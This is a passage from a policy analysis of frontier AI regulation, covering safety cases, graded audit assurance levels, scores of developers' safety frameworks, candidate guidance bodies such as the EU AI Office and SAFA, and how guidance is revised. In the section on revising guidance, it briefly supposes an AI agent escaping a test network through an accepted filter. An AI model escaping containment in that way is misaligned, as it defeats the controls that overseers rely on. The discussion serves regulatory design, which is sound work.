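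A regulator also has to decide when a developer must submit a new case. InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to TechCrunch, which InfoCom cites, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. Perplexity might still serve as an early warning within one company, but a regulator would need a measure it could check to use as a legal trigger.

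### Audits with graded levels of assurance

A safety case is only as reliable as the facts in it, and most of those facts come from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how thoroughly an audit checks them. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. An audit at the highest level could rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about anything important.

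AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, which uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements, is a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Until they are, a regulator that accepts an audit also accepts some risk that the company misled the auditor, so its guidance should not describe audited claims as proven.

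Guidance could use these levels to adjust the burden of proof. For instance, a regulator might ask for an AAL-1 audit from developers that use the published method and an AAL-2 audit from those with an alternative, because nobody else has tried the alternative. The proposal does not include this example. The stricter audit would also make it harder to depart from the guidance, so the regulator should drop the extra demand once an alternative method has a good record.

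Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. For example, a finding that a model without internet access couldn't plan a cyberattack would lapse on the day the developer connected the model to the internet. Auditors would examine slow-changing subjects such as management at regular intervals, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

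Auditors also need a benchmark to audit against. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter on global AI governance, claims that developers have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as staff, but that the globally recognised benchmark that auditors want does not exist. Without one, auditors elsewhere would face much the same limit as those in Illinois.

### How far developers' frameworks are from the template

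In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its competitors for each criterion would have scored 54%.

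| Subject | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

These scores measure written commitments, so a company with careful staff but a vague document would score badly. The assessment records whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. The scoring also involves judgement, although the study publishes its reasons and quotations for all 780 scores. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and it comes from a framework that one of the study's authors helped to write. Some companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their documents.

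Even with those reservations, the gaps match the parts of the template that would be hardest to enforce. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies often hedged important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Some had also weakened their commitments without explaining why, which is hard for outsiders to notice when a company doesn't publish a list of changes.

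A regulator could write guidance on governance fairly quickly by collecting what individual companies already promise. Anthropic's framework, for example, described in some detail an executive role responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero on this. But a regulator that copied the industry's best documents on risk analysis would be accepting methods that leave out most of what the study looked for, because even a combination of every company's best practice would have met only 39% of the standard.

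## Who should write the guidance, update it and judge alternatives?

The body that enforces a requirement should probably also adopt the guidance and judge alternatives to it, because an approval is of little use to a developer if the enforcer can ignore it. But that body doesn't have to write all the guidance itself. Government testing institutes, standards bodies and developers know things that a regulator doesn't, and several have published documents it could use.

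### What the candidates have published

| Body | Closest thing to guidance for frontier AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The Code of Practice | In use, and recognised by the AI Act as a way to show compliance |
| CAISI (US) | Draft advice on preventing misuse of powerful models | Advice, with no federal safety requirement behind it |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Free testing software and advice on evaluating safeguards | Advice, with no frontier AI law behind it |
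| ISO and IEC | Standards on AI risk management and AI management systems | Published in 2023; voluntary, and not written for frontier AI |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Standards for high-risk AI systems | Behind schedule; not aimed at general-purpose models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Reports on how its members test models and set thresholds | Voluntary industry advice |
| Appia Foundation | Planned specifications for assessing AI systems | Launched in June 2026 with the specifications still to write |

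The EU AI Office commissioned its guidance from independent experts, whom it had appointed to chair four working groups, according to a Commission statement republished as theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action* points out that the Office also enforces the duties the Code explains. The Code therefore has a stronger legal position than anything else in the table. But an office may be slow to admit that a text it organised is wrong, as the British government was with its fire-safety guidance.

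CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have both tested frontier models, and OpenAI says their work on its models led to concrete improvements. But neither body can order a developer to do anything, so their documents are only advice until a regulator adopts them. Both are part of government departments, so they are less independent of politicians than of companies.

ISO and the IEC are international bodies that write technical standards by consensus. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares their risk-management standards with the safety frameworks of five developers. The standards do more to make a company justify its risk thresholds and connect test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. The frameworks cover subjects the standards rarely mention, such as testing by outsiders. The standards also tend to be abstract, so a developer could follow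 them and still not know how thoroughly to test a model for hacking ability. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards and the frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its reports are a convenient source on current practice. The Appia Foundation, another industry body, has a wider membership. Its host, the Linux Foundation (2026), lists 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens, but not Anthropic or Meta. Appia plans one set of specifications that contains requirements and guidance, and another that helps assessors check them.

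Appia also wants companies to reuse each other's evidence. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool for which one company supplies the language model, a second adapts it and a third connects it to an employer's systems. Each would provide evidence only for its own part. This could save a lot of repeated work, but it suits ordinary products better than catastrophic risks, which may appear only when someone combines the parts.

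### A standards authority without a regulator

Three leading developers are also planning their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027, without government oversight.

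SAFA's planned tasks are close to those of a guidance author. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice. Its founders are still debating whether it should test models itself, and some think CAISI lacks the resources to test them thoroughly.

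*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that SAFA is modelled on FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokers, and that the developers originally wanted federal oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules, and firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA. SAFA would have no supervisor, and membership would be voluntary. It could still write good technical documents, but a developer that disliked them could leave.

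### Drafting time and model releases

The Code took about nine months to write. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first meeting of all participants to 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. The chairs released drafts in November, December and March, according to the online chronology *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. They missed the legal deadline of 2 May by about ten weeks, although Akin Gump had expected them to meet it (*EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

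Formal standards take much longer, usually about three years according to ISO. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed that date. In October 2025 the organisations allowed the committee to skip a final vote on some drafts, and aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, at least 17 months late. The Commission gave the missing standards as a reason when it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those standards cover products such as recruitment software, so they would not replace the Code even if finished.

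Developers release models far more often than this. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks". The table uses an illustrative interval of eight weeks between a developer's model releases.

| Process | Time | New models in that time |
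|---|---|---|
| Public comments on a draft US nuclear guide | 30 to 60 days | About 1 at most |
| Writing the EU Code | About 9 months | 5 |
| Revising a US nuclear guide | Normally up to a year | 6 or 7 |
| Developing an ISO standard | About 3 years | About 20 |
| European AI standards, if they meet the 2026 target | About 3½ years | About 23 |
| Interval between reviews of an ISO standard | 5 years | About 33 |

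The Code was finished faster partly because it had a legal deadline and a small group of chairs who could settle the text without everyone's agreement. It also left some of the hardest questions open by using words such as "appropriate", and a standards committee could finish sooner by doing the same.

But guidance doesn't have to change with every model. Advice on who in a company may approve a release could last for years, so a formal standards body has time to write it carefully. A list of acceptable hacking tests may be out of date after two or three releases. The regulator should keep that list in a separate document, which a testing institute could revise every few months without reopening the rest of the guidance.

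### Revising guidance after something goes wrong

The NRC reviews its nuclear guides on a ten-year cycle, but it can also review one when inspections, public comments or another event reveal a problem. Staff normally aim to finish a revision within a year of the first draft. They can correct typing errors and formatting without a public draft, but substantive changes normally need one.

A year is too long to wait for a revision if the guidance contributed to an accident. Suppose an agent escapes from a test network through a filter that the guidance accepts. The regulator could suspend its acceptance of the filter within days and publish interim guidance that accepts only disconnected networks. It could then invite comments for 45 days, test better filters and issue an ordinary revision within six months. If it missed that deadline, the interim guidance would lapse, but the filter should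 not automatically become acceptable again.

The NRC's trial-use guides are a partial precedent for interim guidance, because the agency publishes them before taking comments. But the guides don't count as approved methods. A developer that has just lost its accepted method needs more certainty, so interim guidance should state whether following it is enough to comply.

A regulator also needs the legal power to withdraw a bad method. The NRC doesn't always have it. Its staff must leave a guide in place if withdrawing it would impose a new position on plants that rely on it and the staff can't justify that under the backfitting rules. An AI law could avoid this by letting the regulator suspend a method as soon as there is good evidence that it fails.

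Agencies can drop expiry dates that they set for themselves. The NRC put a five-year expiry date on its 2011 instructions to staff on how to write guides, but the 2022 edition doesn't have one. If a legislature wants guidance to expire, it should put the maximum lifetime in the statute.

### Relying on a superseded version

A developer that followed the guidance in good faith shouldn't be penalized because the regulator later changed its mind. Otherwise nobody could safely rely on the guidance. But the regulator doesn't have to let the developer continue the same practice after the change.

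American nuclear plants get both, because what the NRC accepted under an old guide usually stays accepted. That makes some sense for a reactor, where a new method could mean rebuilding a wall. An AI developer can often retest a model or change its filters in days, as long as the model still runs on the developer's servers, so the case for letting developers keep an old method is much weaker.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 February after testing it under the first edition of the guidance, and the second edition comes out on 1 March. The regulator could judge the February release by the first edition and give developers until 1 May to start using the second for new models. If the revision only improved the test, the February model could stay in service without a retest, but if the revision corrected a flaw that might have hidden a dangerous capability, the developer would have to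 retest within, say, 30 days. Ohio gives businesses a year to adopt a revised cybersecurity framework, but a developer releasing a model every eight weeks could put out six more under the old edition in that time.

A retest comes too late once a model's weights are public. Before accepting an old edition of the guidance for an open-weight release, the regulator should check whether a revision is already in preparation.

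### Staff and access for judging alternatives

The number of specialists needed is probably modest. In an invented example, 12 developers each propose three alternatives a year, and each proposal takes two specialists four weeks to judge. That makes 288 weeks of work, or about seven full-time specialists working 44 weeks a year. Recruiting them is harder, because they could earn much more working for a developer.

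The pool of potential advisers is small enough that roles overlap. Asianet Newsable reports that SAFA's possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. If he advised a regulator on an OpenAI proposal, competitors could reasonably object, though his roles aren't evidence of bias. A regulator would need rules on when an adviser must step aside, and enough other advisers to do the work when one does.

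Many countries could not staff this work alone. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance than in setting up institutions. Smaller countries could recognise decisions by a regulator they trust, though European aviation authorities don't have to recognise each other's approvals.

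Assessors need to see more than a written proposal. To judge an automated testing system, for example, they should be able to run it on the model, read the logs of failed attempts and question the engineers privately. But employees may now be unsure what they can tell an assessor. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them say they believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, the law should state what employees may disclose to assessors and protect them for disclosing it.

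Slow decisions about alternatives do less harm here than in an ordinary licensing system, because a developer waiting for an answer can still use the published method and release its model. The regulator therefore does not need to treat its own silence as approval. This works only if the published method is up to date and developers can carry it out at reasonable cost.

### Publishing decisions and protecting secrets

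If the regulator keeps its decisions private, every developer has to prove the same method again. In the example with 36 proposals, suppose 12 of them reuse a method that the regulator has already accepted, and two specialists can check each of those in one week instead of four. The total work falls by a quarter, from 288 specialist-weeks to 216.

A published decision should describe the method, the evidence, and the conditions under which the regulator accepted the method. A second developer would then have to show only that it meets those conditions. For example, if the regulator allowed a company to drop two-person approvals because its chips never release readable weights, a competitor with ordinary chips could not rely on the decision. Refusals are worth publishing too, at least without the company's name, because they show other developers how much evidence is enough.

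The company that pays to prove that a new method works may resent handing it to competitors. The regulator could delay publishing the method for a few months or let later users share the cost. Any delay should be short, because a better safety method does more good if everyone uses it.

Some details would help attackers if published. The NRC shows a few of its guides only to people with security clearance. Its website lists their numbers and titles and explains how to request a copy, and the agency publishes redacted versions where possible. Industry representatives with clearance can comment on the drafts. An AI regulator could handle its decisions on defences against hostile states the same way.

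### Do companies write the rules they must follow?

Companies are helping to write the documents that assessors may use to judge them. Nemko Digital, which assesses AI products and is a founding member of Appia, says that members write the specifications and that joining early is a chance to shape them. Clubic points out that Appia's founders include companies whose practices the EU's AI Act is meant to control, and an insurer whose business would benefit if more AI systems became certifiable.

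Companies' participation doesn't prove capture, which would mean that the guidance serves them at the public's expense. Attendance figures aren't a good test of capture either. CSIS reports that AI model providers made up only 4% of the roughly 1,000 participants at the Code's first plenary, and other industry 21%, but the AI Office also held a separate workshop for model providers. Outsiders had some influence too. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found, says the drafters took its feedback into account. To find out who gained most, researchers would have to trace specific changes between drafts to the people who asked for them.

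The argument for giving industry a role is that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* observes. The article discusses a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings to develop safety standards, but the agreement doesn't specify what auditors should test.

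*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, defends this approach. It argues that letting companies choose auditors without a government licence avoids the usual problems of licensing, and that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. But that threat would do little to constrain a company that had promised very little. Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, calls self-policing "no substitute for hard law".

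Developers' technical knowledge is a good reason to let them propose tests and point out errors in draft guidance. But how much risk the public should accept isn't a technical question, so that knowledge is a poor reason to let them decide it.

The regulator can use industry's knowledge and still keep control by adopting an industry document section by section, as the NRC does when it endorses one with exceptions. It should publish each draft, record who asked for each important change, and explain why it accepted it. The same openness would help in the Code's Signatory Taskforce. Appia plans an advisory council of academics, officials and civil society groups, which is useful, but Appia's members will still write the specifications.

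Assessors need funding that doesn't depend on pleasing a developer. In the CNBC article, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay them. The regulator could charge every developer a fee and hire the assessors itself. Developers would still bear the cost, but assessors would not risk losing a client by reporting problems.

Meetings between competitors also create an antitrust problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. It suggests that the White House agreement might let companies cooperate on safety without breaching antitrust law, but that seems doubtful because the agreement has no legal force. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety standards, on condition that a regulator attends the meetings and publishes the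 results.

Industry guidance can also be too demanding. Large developers might favour expensive tests that they already run and smaller competitors can't afford. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. This is another reason for the regulator to judge alternatives. A small developer could then prove to the regulator, rather than to its competitors, that a cheaper test works as well.
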